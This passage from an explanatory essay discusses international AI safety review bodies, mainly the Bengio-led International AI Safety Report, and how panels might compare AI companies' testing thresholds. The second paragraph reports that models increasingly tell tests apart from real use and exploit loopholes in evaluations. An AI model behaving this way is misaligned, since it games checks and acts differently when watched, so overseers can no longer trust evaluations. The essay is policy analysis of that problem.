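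The second body grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write a survey of AI's capabilities and risks and how well safeguards work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. Between them the group published two short updates, in October and November 2025, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The OPCW's working group on AI later reached much the same conclusion about its own subject but set no date for another review.

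At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year, so an annual report is too infrequent to warn of danger from a particular model. The experts also rely mainly on published evidence, and the most capable models may be unreleased. But they can examine assumptions that all the companies share. The 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A single company might treat this as a fault in one model, but a survey of many models can show that the usual method of testing is becoming less reliable.

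International reviewers can also assess dangers that no single developer is in a position to see, such as an attack that uses several companies' models, or models that anyone can download and alter. They can print disagreements, whereas the three governments did not print Sweden's doubts in 1980. They write for governments, which control many of the slowest responses, such as replacing weak cryptography in public systems or requiring checks on DNA orders.

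The OPCW's board set a useful precedent in its work on irritants when it applied one definition to 60 chemicals. A panel could do the same with the main AI companies' thresholds and testing rules, and publish which ones would flag the same model at the same time. No company can do this alone, because it would need its rivals' test results. The panels would need those results too, and neither panel has the power to demand them.
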